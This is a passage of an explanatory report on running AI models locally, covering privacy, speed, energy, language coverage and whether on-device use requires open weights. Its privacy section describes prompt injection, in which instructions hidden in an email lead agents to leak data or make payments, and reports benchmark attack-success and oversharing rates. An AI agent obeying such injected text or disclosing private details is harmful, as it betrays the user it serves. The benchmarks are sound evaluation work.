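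They also warn that deleting the original isn't enough. A meeting note, for example, can leave behind a summary, search index entries, facts the assistant inferred, and logs. Each of these can contain private information, and a backup may hold more copies.

### Agents that disclose too much

An agent can leak information even if the app's developer is honest and nobody steals the device. It has to write to other people to do its job, and it may tell them more than they need to know. Meta published two relevant test results on the model card for Muse Glimmer, its 30-billion-parameter model for local agents.

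Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) developed the first test, *CIMemories*, mostly at Meta. It uses the idea of contextual integrity, which holds that whether sharing information is acceptable depends on the setting. For instance, a patient should tell a doctor about a diagnosis but usually has no reason to tell a landlord.

The researchers invented ten people, each with an average of 147 personal details covering health, money, relationships and other subjects. They gave a model all of one person's details as its "memory" and asked it to write messages for various purposes, such as applying for a bank loan. Another model then checked which details each message revealed. The researchers had GPT-5 judge whether each detail belonged in a message from the viewpoints of people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy. They counted only the details that received the same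 judgment from all three viewpoints, which excluded borderline cases.

It produces two scores. The violation rate is the share of details the model revealed at least once where it should have withheld them. Coverage, which the original paper calls completeness, is the share of necessary details it included. Coverage matters because a model could get a perfect violation rate by revealing nothing.

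Since a single slip is enough to count, violations build up with use. If a model has probability *p* of revealing a certain detail each time it writes a message, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* messages is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each message has a 5% chance of causing a privacy violation, the chance of at least one violation is about 23% after five messages. Mireshghallah and colleagues saw a similar effect in GPT-5, whose violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when they ran each of the 40 prompts five times.

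The second test, Siren AgentDojo, measures resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent act against its user. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the technical report by Meta's Muse Glimmer team, describes 949 scenarios that combine 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel booking, office work and online shopping with 35 malicious goals. An automated attacker could try several times in each scenario. The attack success rate is how often the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending out private data or making a payment. Utility is how often it completed the user's task despite the attack.

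Meta ran both tests on all three models itself.

| Model | CIMemories: violations (lower is better) | CIMemories: coverage (higher is better) | Siren AgentDojo: attack success (lower is better) | Siren AgentDojo: utility (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 26.4% | 64.8% | 28.4% | 94.2% |
| Gemma4-31B (Google) | 12.1% | 53.0% | 25.6% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (Alibaba) | 53.4% | 66.9% | 40.3% | 92.7% |

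If Meta kept the original definition, the 26.4% is the share of sensitive details that Muse Glimmer wrongly revealed at some point during the test. It doesn't measure how many messages contained a leak. Gemma had less than half as many violations as Muse Glimmer but also left out more of what the recipients needed. Qwen had twice as many violations as Muse Glimmer and included only slightly more useful information, so disclosing more doesn't always make the messages much more useful.

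The attack results are worrying for a model that Meta intends for managing people's files and messages. The attacks succeeded about a quarter of the time even against Gemma, the most resistant of the three models. These attackers were persistent, so the rates don't predict how often an ordinary user would be harmed.

With reasoning set to "high", 49.2% of Muse Glimmer's helpful replies on a third test, PrivacyLens, exposed information that should have stayed private. The figure was 59.6% at both the lowest and highest settings, so more reasoning didn't reliably reduce these leaks.

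Meta got these results after training the model specifically against oversharing. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the company showed the model examples of appropriate messages, then rewarded it for including necessary information and penalised it for adding more. When Mireshghallah and colleagues simply told models to respect privacy, the models tended to share everything or nothing.

Cloud models have this problem too, so moving a model onto a laptop neither causes nor cures it. In the original CIMemories tests, the cloud models' violation rates ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 46.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures are only roughly comparable with Meta's, because the models date from 2024 and 2025 and the tests used a different model as judge.

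Phone-sized models overshare too, though training can reduce it. *It Takes Two* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on CIMemories and found a violation rate of about 26% after 48 tasks. A new training method kept the rate below 5%. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that harmless-looking fine-tuning, such as training a model to be more helpful, can make it worse at keeping information private. Anyone can fine-tune an open model, so Meta's scores may not hold for the modified versions that people download from others.

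Giving the agent less information is a more direct remedy. In *HEAMS* (2026), a study of memory systems for agents, a model with a person's whole history in its prompt leaked 50.8% of the items it should have withheld, compared with 1.2% when it had no memory. One memory system with a rule to retrieve only what a task needed leaked 16.7%. With this rule, the agent included less of the permitted information than with the whole history (57.5% compared with 96.5%), but more of its replies were both helpful and free of leaks (46.0% compared with 29.1%).

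That is a problem for local agents, whose selling point is that users can safely give them access to everything. An agent with more access can disclose more by mistake. Meta recommends asking for human confirmation before an agent does something irreversible. Sending a message is usually irreversible, so an app that followed this advice would show the user each invitation before sending it, though this would catch only the mistakes the user noticed.

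### Private servers in the cloud

Local processing compares well with an ordinary cloud service on privacy, but less well with confidential cloud computing, where the model runs in a data centre on hardware and software designed to stop even the operator from reading the data. Apple's Private Cloud Compute works this way and handles requests that are too demanding for the model on an iPhone.

In Apple's design, the phone encrypts a request so that only certain servers can open it. Before sending anything, the phone checks a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the servers' software, and it sends the request only if that software appears in a public log. The server is supposed to delete the request after answering. Apple also provides a research environment where outsiders can inspect the software. Chung and Badhe explain that in a longer conversation, the service keeps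 some encrypted working data between turns but can't read it without keys from the user's device.

If all this works as specified, Apple can't read, store or train on the prompts, which is most of what people hope to gain from local processing. Users can also use a model too large to run on their phone. Google has built a similar service, Private AI Compute, and published its design. The security company NCC Group has done a limited review of it.

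Users still have to trust Apple, which designs the servers, writes their software and controls the phone software that checks them. A serious hardware flaw or a malicious phone update could defeat the protection. Chung and Badhe deliberately excluded malicious providers and subtle hardware attacks from their analysis.

They also distinguish between what Apple has specified and what anyone has demonstrated. Attestation can show which software is running, but not that the software uses data only for the user's purpose. An independent examination covered how Apple provisions the servers, not how the AI service behaves. Private Cloud Compute also can't show that the phone sent no more than the request needed, because its protections begin only after the phone has assembled the request. If the service passes information to an outside tool, a report lets the user find out later, but it doesn't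 show how long the tool's operator will keep the information.

A cloud service can document its data handling as well as an on-device service, or better. Chung and Badhe rated products' published rules on keeping and deleting data on a scale from 0 to 3. They gave Apple's cloud service, Private Cloud Compute, a 2, the same as Android's interface for Gemini Nano. Apple's interface for its on-device models got a 1. The scores rate the documents, not how well each product protects people.

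Local processing still requires less trust in one respect. A user who disconnects a laptop can be sure that no provider is receiving the prompt at that moment, without relying on attestations or public logs. This is an advantage for someone who wants to discuss a medical problem with a chatbot and then delete the conversation. It matters less for the app that sends calendar invitations, because the guests receive the same text wherever the model runs.

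## Are local models faster, and who gains access?

Meta's other claim for Llama 3.2 was that running it locally is faster. A local model avoids the round trip to a data centre, but for any reply longer than a sentence or two, most of the wait is computation, and a phone computes much more slowly than a server.

### The first token and the rest

A user waits twice, once for the reply to begin and again for it to finish:

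total time = wait for the first token + (tokens in the reply ÷ tokens per second)

Abstreiter and colleagues explain that the two waits depend on different parts of the hardware. Before producing the first token, the model has to process the prompt. It can process all the prompt's tokens at once, so this wait depends mostly on how fast the chip can do arithmetic. The model then produces one token at a time, and for each one the chip has to read the weights from memory again. This reading takes longer than the arithmetic, so memory speed determines how quickly the model produces the rest of its response.

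Hugging Face's *Llama-v3.2-1B-Instruct*, a page about a version of Meta's 1B model for Qualcomm chips, gives speeds for a test phone with a Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5. The first token takes 0.05 seconds for a prompt of up to 128 tokens and 1.72 seconds for one of 4,096 tokens. The model then generates 36.9 tokens per second, so a 200-token reply takes another 5.4 seconds. The 4,096-token figure may have been calculated rather than timed, because the longer wait is almost exactly 32 times the shorter one and 4,096 is 32 times 128.

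Qualcomm (2026) puts average reading speed at about 4 to 7 tokens per second. Someone who reads a reply as it appears gains little from a model that generates much faster than that. Extra speed matters more when the user needs the finished result, such as a calendar invitation, or when the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

### Why memory limits generation speed

If the chip reads all the weights once per token, the highest possible speed is roughly:

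tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from memory each second. Meta timed its smaller compressed version of Muse Glimmer, which takes up 16.8 GB, on an Apple M4 Max laptop chip and an NVIDIA RTX 5090 graphics card. Apple's *MacBook Pro Technical Specifications* lists two versions of the M4 Max with different bandwidths, and Meta's model card doesn't specify which one was tested. The RTX 5090's bandwidth figure comes from The FPS Review's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition Video Card Specifications*.

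| Chip | Memory bandwidth | Limit by the formula | Meta's measurement | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 Max, slower version | 410 GB/s | 24.4 tokens/s | 23.7 tokens/s | 97% |
| M4 Max, faster version | 546 GB/s | 32.5 tokens/s | 23.7 tokens/s | 73% |
| RTX 5090 | 1,792 GB/s | 106.7 tokens/s | 74.9 tokens/s | 70% |

Meta probably used the faster M4 Max, because its 73% is close to the result for the RTX 5090, while 97% on the slower version would be remarkably efficient. Real speeds fall short of the limit because the chip also reads the key-value cache and does the arithmetic, and because software adds overhead.

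The formula explains why quantization speeds up generation. Meta's *Introducing quantized Llama models with increased speed and a reduced memory footprint* (2024) reports that quantization made the Llama 3.2 models 56% smaller on average. By the formula, generation should then be about 2.3 times as fast, and Meta measured an average of 2.5 times on a OnePlus 12. Prompt processing, which is limited by arithmetic, became 4.2 times as fast. Smaller weights can't account for all of that gain, but Meta had also switched much of the arithmetic to 8-bit numbers and used code tuned for the phone's Arm processor.

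Microsoft's 4-bit Phi-3-mini generated more than 12 tokens per second on an iPhone 14, according to the *Phi-3 Technical Report*. Generating each token requires reading all 1.8 GB of the model's weights, so the phone must have read at least 21.6 GB per second. That is about an eightieth of the RTX 5090's memory bandwidth, but it is enough to generate text faster than a person reads.

Developers can get around the limit in two ways. A mixture-of-experts model such as gpt-oss-20b reads only part of its weights for each token, so it generates faster than its total size suggests. Speculative decoding adds a small "drafter" model that predicts several tokens ahead. The main model checks these predictions together, so reading the weights once can yield several tokens. Muse Glimmer's drafter predicts blocks of 16 tokens and takes up another 1.6 GB. With it, Meta measured 37.8 tokens per second on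 the M4 Max and 233.4 on the RTX 5090, more than twice the limit in the table.

Muse Glimmer also reasons before every answer, and users can reduce this reasoning but can't turn it off. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about 42 seconds to begin on an M4 Max laptop, or 26 seconds with the drafter. On an RTX 5090 graphics card with the drafter, it takes about 4 seconds. Meta describes these speeds as "fast enough for fluid conversation", which is true of the graphics card but doubtful for the laptop when a question requires long reasoning.

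### Heat and battery

Developers usually publish the speed of a device that starts cool. Phones have no fans, so they slow their chips when they get hot. Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Inference at the Edge*, measured this effect by running the same 4-bit, 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on four devices. They gave each device a 258-token prompt asking for a long essay on consciousness, and repeated it 20 times with one-second breaks.

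| Device | Average wait for the first token | Tokens per second | Length of each reply | Battery used by 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 0.5 s | 40.5 at best, 23.7 when hot | 819 tokens | 5% |
| Galaxy S24 Ultra | 91 s | 12.2 at best, 10.4 when hot | 646 tokens | 7%, with the screen off |
| Laptop with RTX 4050 graphics, on battery | 2.0 s | 131.7 | 1,789 tokens | 12% |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with a Hailo-10H AI chip | 1.3 s | 6.9 | 564 tokens | Not applicable |

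The iPhone slowed down by the third essay and had lost 41.5% of its top speed by the end. Even then, it generated text several times faster than most people read. The Samsung phone lost less speed, but only after the researchers turned off its screen, limited the length of the text and split the prompt into small pieces. In earlier runs without these settings, the phone slowed its graphics chip to a minimum speed. Splitting the prompt is also the main reason for the 91-second wait, which Tummalapalli and colleagues warn is not a fair measure of the chip.

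The Raspberry Pi kept a steady speed at under 2 watts, but a 500-token reply would take it about 72 seconds. That speed would suit an overnight summary better than a conversation. Abstreiter and colleagues used a Raspberry Pi 5 without the extra AI chip and had to fit a heatsink because the board overheated in their first experiments.

Battery use looks modest. The researchers estimate that an iPhone could write about 400 such essays on one charge. A few questions a day would hardly affect the battery, but an agent that works through messages all day would drain it noticeably. The researchers tested one unit of each device with one model and one prompt, and each device ran different software, so the results don't show that iPhones are generally faster than Samsung phones.

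Short breaks do little to help a hot phone. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) examined training, which loads the chip differently from answering questions, but the heat escapes in the same way. Training speed fell from 166 tokens per second on a cold phone to between 83 and 89, and stayed there. Adding a three-second pause after each step made the steps themselves faster, but the phone completed 21 to 22% fewer of them per hour. Two minutes of rest after every ten minutes of work also reduced the total by 11 to 12%.

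It is less clear whether a slower phone also uses more energy. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) argues that it can, because each reply takes longer, and recommends that apps switch to a smaller model when the phone gets hot. On the Galaxy S24 Ultra, however, the final run was the slowest but used the least energy per token, 128 millijoules against an average of 146. The screen was off in that test. With the screen on, the display would use more energy the longer a reply took, so both findings could be right.

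### When the cloud answers sooner

A cloud model adds a network delay, and sometimes a queue, but its chips have much faster memory. Whether the cloud or local model finishes first depends mainly on the length of the reply. Suppose a server takes one second to deliver its first token, including the network trip, and then generates 100 tokens per second. The iPhone 16 Pro in the table begins its reply sooner, after 0.27 to 0.54 seconds. It also finishes sooner if the reply is shorter than about 50 tokens when the phone is cool, or about 15 when it is hot. For a 300-token reply, the server needs 4 seconds and the hot iPhone about 13.

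A phone has a speed advantage for suggested replies, autocomplete and short commands, and when the connection is poor. A long prompt reduces this advantage because the phone takes longer than the server to process it.

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, compared the same models on different hardware. A 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B took 36.8 seconds per question on an iPhone 16 Pro and 3.5 seconds on an M4 Max. This is about what the bandwidth formula predicts, since the M4 Max reads from memory nine times as fast. They also compared an M4 Max with a server containing eight NVIDIA H100 chips, using tasks with many steps:

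| Test | Model | M4 Max | Server |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | MiniMax-M2.5 | 51.6 s | 4.7 s |
| GAIA | Qwen3-30B | 13.4 s | 1.2 s |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | MiniMax-M2.5 | 22.3 s | 2.0 s |
| TerminalBench | GPT-OSS-120B | 31.5 s | 3.0 s |

The server was about ten times as fast in every case. These times leave out network delay, but a normal connection wouldn't add the 12 to 47 seconds needed to make the server as slow as the local device. A commercial provider also shares its chips among many customers, so each might wait longer than in this test. Even so, local agents do long tasks, where running locally adds the most time.

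### Offline use and the price of "free"

Offline use is the clearest gain in access, since a cloud model doesn't work without a connection. The user still needs a connection to download the model. At 10 megabits per second, Meta's 4-bit Llama 3.2 1B takes about 15 minutes to download, and the smaller version of Muse Glimmer takes nearly four hours. The download may be expensive for someone who pays for mobile data by the gigabyte, and each new version costs the same again.

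Small models are also less reliable on facts when they are offline. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* says that Phi-3-mini "simply does not have the capacity to store too much 'factual knowledge'", and suggests connecting it to a search engine. In one example, the model answers a question about the Winter Olympics wrongly on its own and correctly after a web search. Someone on a plane or in a village without coverage can't search the web. An encyclopedia stored on the phone could replace some of what a search provides, but it would take up more space.

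Size isn't the only reason for Phi-3-mini's weakness on facts. It scored 64.0% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Microsoft's larger Phi-3-small, with 7 billion parameters, scored only 58.1%, while Mistral 7B, a model of similar size, scored 75.2%. Microsoft chose the Phi-3 training text to teach reasoning, so a developer who wanted a more knowledgeable small model could choose different text.

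A local model has no usage fees, but the user pays for the hardware and electricity. The electricity is usually cheap. An RTX 5090 uses up to 575 watts, according to NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090*, so at Meta's measured speed without a drafter it would need at most 2.1 kilowatt-hours to generate a million tokens, not counting the rest of the computer. The hardware is the larger expense. Someone who spends an extra $1,000 on a computer to avoid a cloud service that charges $1 per million tokens would have to generate a billion tokens to break even, even if electricity were free. That would take the RTX 5090 about five months of nonstop work. The financial case is much better for a model that runs on a phone the user already owns, because the extra cost is close to zero.

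Running a model locally also tends to waste energy. A server can process many people's requests together and use each reading of the weights for all of them. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that handling 64 requests at once on an NVIDIA B200, a data-centre chip, cut the energy per request by a factor of 11 to 20. For Qwen3-8B, the energy fell from 6,449 joules to 548. A person at home usually makes one request at a time, so they can't get this saving.

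The same study simulated a day of 80.2 million requests, sending the easier ones to four small models on M4 Max computers and the rest to a very large model in the cloud. When the system picked the right model 80% of the time, it used 64% less energy and cost 59% less than sending everything to the large model. The researchers attribute most of the saving to the smaller models rather than to local hardware. A provider could therefore get much of the benefit by running the small models in its own data centre.

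### Which phones and which languages

The phones in these speed tests are better than the ones many people own. The iPhone 16 Pro has 8 GB of memory and the Galaxy S24 Ultra has 12 GB, while new entry-level phones have around 4 GB. Meta confirmed similar relative speed gains for both Llama 3.2 models on a Galaxy S24+, but only for the 1B model on the older Galaxy S22. It also limited the quantized models to shorter texts, up to about 8,000 tokens, because phones have little memory to spare.

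Sales figures probably overstate how many people have phones that can run local models, because they count new phones, and many people use old or second-hand ones. Cheaper phones also tend to have slower memory, which slows generation. The people with the worst connections, who would gain most from an offline model, are therefore likely to have phones that can run only the smallest models.

Language is another barrier. Microsoft mostly restricted Phi-3-mini to English. A later version, Phi-3.5-mini, had more multilingual training, but it still did much worse on a multilingual version of the MMLU exam questions than on the English one. Microsoft tested other models too:

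| Model | Parameters | English | Multilingual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 69.0% | 55.4% | 13.6 points |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 60.3% | 47.4% | 12.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 68.1% | 56.2% | 11.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | 71.3% | 63.8% | 7.5 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | Cloud only, size not published | 77.2% | 72.9% | 4.3 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Cloud only, size not published | 78.7% | 77.2% | 1.5 points |

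In these 2024 figures, performance dropped much more for small models than for the two cloud models when users switched from English. Training explains part of the difference, since Gemma 2 9B did far better than Llama 3.1 8B at almost the same size. Newer small models support many more languages, but a list of supported languages doesn't show how well a model works in each one.

Some developers also exclude languages explicitly. Under the terms reproduced in Hugging Face's *Llama3.2 1B Instruct*, use in any language not listed as supported is "out of scope". People can fine-tune an open model for a missing language, as INSAIT did for Bulgarian, but they need enough text in that language, someone with the skills, and permission under the licence.

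### How many questions can local models answer?

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried to measure the share of questions that local models can handle. They collected about a million questions. Half were real ChatGPT prompts from the WildChat dataset, most of the rest were reasoning problems, and 38,500 were exam questions from MMLU Pro and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test. On the chat prompts, a local model succeeded if GPT-4o judged its reply at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model. On the other questions, its answer had to match a reference answer.

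The abstract gives a figure of 88.7%, but this requires choosing the best of more than 20 models for every question, with knowledge of which one got it right. On multiple-choice questions, having many attempts helps a great deal. If 20 models each guessed at random among MMLU Pro's ten options, at least one would be right 88% of the time. Someone with a single model gets a lower success rate:

| Model | Weights at 4 bits, by the formula | Share answered adequately |
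|---|---|---|
| Best of more than 20 models for each question | Varies | 88.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60 GB | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 GB | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 GB | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 GB | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2 GB | 49.3% |

A 4-bit Qwen3-4B on an iPhone 16 Pro scored 38.0% on a subset of the questions, compared with 44.5% for the 4-bit version on an M4 Max. The researchers attribute the difference to the phone's compression method and limited memory. They count GPT-OSS-120B as local because it uses no more than 20 billion of its 120 billion parameters for each token. But the device still has to store all of them, and the M4 Max in the study had 128 GB of memory, 16 times as much as a typical new phone or budget laptop.

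These percentages aren't quite shares of real queries. The result for GPT-OSS-120B matches a plain average of its scores on the four sets of questions, which gives the exams as much weight as half a million real prompts. On the real prompts alone, the best single local model succeeded 88.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% on the reasoning problems. Local models therefore handle everyday requests for writing and advice much better than the overall figure suggests. But the researchers removed all non-English chat prompts and looked mainly at single questions without follow-up.

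Local models did far worse on multi-step tasks. Qwen3-30B, running on an M4 Max, completed 6.4% of GAIA tasks, and the much larger MiniMax-M2.5 completed 14.2%. Newer models of a similar size are better at this kind of work. Muse Glimmer, for example, scored 43.3 on Gaia2, a related test.

Phone features often require less from a model because the user supplies the text. In *SmartBench*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on 2,973 examples in Chinese. They based the 20 tasks on AI features from Apple, Huawei, Xiaomi and other phone makers. GPT-4 Turbo scored the replies from 1 to 10. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the five models.

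| Task | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| Answer questions about one document | 8.4 to 9.4 |
| Answer questions about personal notes | 8.8 to 9.4 |
| Summarise messages | 5.9 to 8.1 |
| Answer questions from several search results | 4.8 to 6.8 |
| Suggest a reply to a message | 3.1 to 6.7 |
| Sort notifications | 2.1 to 4.9 |
| Correct errors in a text | 1.2 to 3.7 |

The models handled a single document well but did poorly at combining search results. This weakens Microsoft's argument that a search engine makes up for a small model's poor memory for facts, since the model still has to interpret what the search returns. The phone maker vivo led the project, and its own BlueLM-3B had the best average score, 7.03. MiniCPM3-4B, an open model from another developer, scored 6.94.

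The companies' examples of wider access often involve farms, schools or clinics. Saad-Falcon and colleagues give separate results for questions in these fields, though only for GPT-OSS-120B, a model far too large for a phone:

| Field | Real chat prompts | MMLU Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 87.2% | 77.8% | 45.9% |
| Education and libraries | 90.6% | 77.4% | 43.2% |
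| Healthcare practitioners | 88.9% | 78.8% | 48.0% |

Even this large model got more than half of the specialist questions wrong. Microsoft's example of a farmer who photographs a diseased leaf would be harder for a model on a phone, which would have to interpret an image and recall the right treatment, perhaps in a language it handles badly. The farmer could lose part of the crop because of a wrong answer and, without a connection, would have no easy way to check it. Finding out whether such advice does more good than harm would take a field trial comparing the harvests of farmers with and without the model, because a benchmark can't measure that.

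## Does on-device use require open weights?

Companies tend to praise local use and open release in the same announcement and leave readers to connect the two. Written out in steps, the connection would be:

1. Running a model locally brings privacy, speed and wider access.
2. A model can run locally only if its weights are on the user's device.
3. Users therefore need a copy of the weights.
4. So the developer should release the weights openly.

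The first step is only partly true, since apps can still send data elsewhere and a server often finishes sooner. The second and third are sound. The fourth doesn't follow, because someone can have a copy of a model without being free to use it as they like. Similarly, a subscriber to a streaming app can download a film and watch it on a plane but can't edit it, and the app may delete it when the subscription ends. A developer can put weights inside an operating system, a browser or an app without licensing them to the public.

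### Closed models that run locally

Google has done this on Android phones since 2023 with Gemini Nano, whose first two versions had 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters. According to Google's *Gemini Nano*, a guide for developers, the model runs inside AICore, a part of Android that apps can call. When an app sends a prompt, AICore checks it against Google's safety filters, runs the model on the phone's chip, checks the reply and returns it to the app. It keeps no record of the prompt or the reply. AICore has no direct internet access, so new versions of the model must be downloaded by a separate program whose code Google has published.

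Google recommends Gemini Nano, whose weights it has not openly released, for apps that need privacy and low cost, and says it works without a network connection. Google claims much the same for Gemma, whose weights anyone can download. So by Google's account, these benefits don't depend on open weights.

In April 2026 Google said that Nano was available on over 140 million devices. That is roughly one in twenty Android devices, based on the more than 3 billion active devices Google counted in 2021.

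The figure doesn't cover Chrome, which has its own copy of Nano for websites to use. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that the browser tests the computer's graphics chip, then downloads a version with around 4 billion parameters or a smaller one with around 2 billion. Chrome downloads nothing if the hardware is too weak. *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the model takes up about 4 GB, but the computer needs about 20 GB of free space before Chrome will download it.

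Some people had a copy without knowing it. The computer scientist Alexander Hanff complained in 2026 that Chrome downloads the file without asking, and an Engadget reporter found it on his own Mac (*Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*). Users can turn the feature off in Chrome's settings.

In 2025, Apple opened its on-device model to other companies' apps through a programming interface called the Foundation Models framework, which developers can use for free. Apple (2025) named the journaling app Stoic among the first to use it. Stoic can process private journal entries on the phone, even though Apple has never published the model's weights. The latest version of the model, AFM 3 Core, has 3 billion parameters and belongs to a family that Apple built with Google. At launch, the framework worked on the iPhone 15 Pro, the iPhone 16 series, and iPads and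 Macs with Apple's own chips, according to PhoneArena. Apple lists the supported devices but gives no total.

Microsoft's equivalent is Phi Silica, a 3.3-billion-parameter model announced in May 2024. It comes with Windows on Copilot+ PCs, which have at least 16 GB of memory and a section of the chip designed for AI. Microsoft developed it from Phi-3.5-mini, which it had released under the MIT licence. Google similarly built the newest Nano on Gemma 4. Both companies therefore offer closely related open and closed models, and both kinds run locally. Microsoft hasn't said how many computers have Phi Silica, and the memory requirement alone excludes the 8 GB laptops that have returned to shops.

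A company can offer on-device use without openly releasing a model's weights, even if it doesn't own an operating system. When Mistral AI launched Ministral 3B in October 2024, developers could use it through Mistral's servers for $0.04 per million tokens, or negotiate a commercial licence to run it on their own hardware. A maker of translation earbuds could have licensed the model and put it in its products, giving customers the offline use and privacy that Mistral advertised, but a student with a laptop could have used the model only through a server. The number of devices that ran it under these licences isn't public.

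### Permission to build

Supporters of open weights reply that a platform owner decides what people may do with a closed model, even on their own phones. Google's *ML Kit GenAI API Additional Terms of Service*, dated May 2025, prohibit developers from using Nano in apps aimed at under-18s, in clinical practice, to give medical advice or to develop competing models. They also allow developers to use it only for features that Google's documentation describes.

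These rules exclude much of what schools and clinics might want. A developer making a homework helper for twelve-year-olds in a village with no signal couldn't use Gemini Nano under Google's terms, but could use Gemma 4, because its Apache 2.0 licence has no age limit.

There are technical limits too. According to Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*, AICore rejects requests from an app that makes too many in a short time or uses too much battery over a longer period. It also serves an app only while that app is on the screen, so an agent couldn't use Nano to work through someone's messages while the phone was in their pocket. The limits are sensible, because a background agent would drain the battery whoever made the model. With an open model, though, the app's developer and the user have more control over the trade-off between background work and battery life.

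Apple is more permissive about use. In a reply on Apple's developer forum (*I did well on iOS a decade ago*), Chen wrote that the on-device model "doesn't have any limit", while developers must meet certain criteria to use Private Cloud Compute, Apple's confidential cloud service. Apple could change this, because its usage terms allow it to limit current and future AI features.

Developers can specialise Apple's model for a task by adding adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. A contract clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples* requires them to keep each adapter compatible with the current release of the model, and states that the app may otherwise stop working with the current operating system. Developers who fine-tune an open model don't have to update it once it works.

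Even a developer who wants to follow the rules may not know what they allow. Apple has a command-line tool that lets other programs on a Mac use Apple's model, but the legal notice forbids programmatic use "except as expressly permitted". One developer asked on Apple's forum whether an app distributed to the public could rely on the tool (*Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?*).

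Google lets developers use its built-in model, Nano, or run their own. In a 2026 talk published by AI Engineer, which runs conferences for developers, Google's speakers recommended Nano for on-device tasks and a separate program, LiteRT-LM, for developers who need something "much more customizable" and want to run their own models. Running separate models takes more storage, because all apps can share the copy of Nano in AICore, while five apps that each included the 4-bit Llama 3.2 1B would take up more than 5 GB. A phone maker could save storage in the same way by building an open model into the system for apps to share.

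Websites have less choice of model than apps. They reach Nano in Chrome through the Prompt API, which connects them to whatever model the browser contains. MDN's *Prompt API*, a reference page for web developers, notes that two browser vendors oppose the interface. One is Mozilla, whose Jake Archibald warned of "severe negative consequences" for compatibility between browsers, CyberInsider reported. A prompt tuned for Nano may work badly in Microsoft's Edge, which uses Phi-4-mini. Phi-4-mini has open weights, but a website using the API still can't choose its model. A website could supply its own model instead, but visitors would have to wait for a very large download.

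### Inspecting a model and keeping it

Outsiders can test how a closed local model behaves by giving it prompts, but they need the weights to study how it works inside. They also need to know which version they tested. Android lets an app look up Nano's version. Chrome doesn't let a website do this, but a person can find the version on an internal settings page.

The version matters because Chrome replaces the model without prompting the user, downloading the new version in the background and switching to it while the browser is running. If disk space runs low, Chrome deletes the model, even mid-session, and doesn't download it again until a website or extension requests it. Someone who relies on the model offline, such as on a flight, could find it missing.

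A downloaded copy of an open model doesn't change or disappear like this, which helps a researcher who wants to repeat an experiment or a clinic that has spent months checking one version. Keeping an old version also means keeping its faults. Most people will never handle a weights file. They use an app, and its maker can replace an open model in the next update just as Google can replace Nano. The people who can keep a version are therefore mainly developers and users with some technical skill.

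### Devices that platform owners leave out

Before the Pixel 11, Google listed 66 phones and tablets from 13 brands that support Nano's ready-made features. Apps can send Nano their own prompts on only 60 of them. The other six include Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones, where an app can use Nano to summarise an article but not to do a task that Google hasn't provided for.

Some devices that the models' owners don't support can still run a small model. The Galaxy S24 Ultra isn't on Google's list, yet Tummalapalli and colleagues ran a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on it. Microsoft ran Phi-3-mini on an iPhone 14, which Apple's framework doesn't support. On computers, Nano needs Google's own build of Chrome. According to the blog post *You can finally use the new Prompt API*, it doesn't work in the versions of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, that Linux distributions supply. Chrome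 on Android and iPhones doesn't support the Prompt API either, according to Google's *The Prompt API*.

The newest version, Gemini Nano 4, started with an even shorter list. In August 2026 Google named only seven supported phones, four Pixel 11 models and three Samsung foldables (Keverenge, 2026, *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?*). Only the Pixels had Rambler, a dictation feature that tidies rambling speech. By November, *Gemini Intelligence* (Thirumalai, 2026) had announced features such as Rambler for more devices, including the Pixel 10 and a Motorola phone.

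In July, Google released a version of its open model Gemma 4 E2B, which has 5 billion parameters, for the AI processor in its Pixel phones. In *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone*, Bonggolto (2026) described offline trip planning and smart-home control on the Pixel 10. App developers could therefore use Gemma 4 on the Pixel 10 even though the phone was not on August's list for Nano 4.

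Google's guide suggests that apps on phones without Nano send requests to a larger Gemini model in the cloud. The same app could then process a message privately on an expensive phone but send it to Google's servers from a cheap one. A developer could include an open model in the app so that more phones could process messages locally, but those phones would still need enough memory.

### Getting weights out of a device

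Once a company has put weights on millions of devices, it can't be sure they will stay secret. Google's terms forbid developers to extract Nano's weights, though the rule isn't evidence that anyone has done so. A company can encrypt the weights, but the device has to decrypt them to run the model, so a determined owner may be able to copy them at that point.

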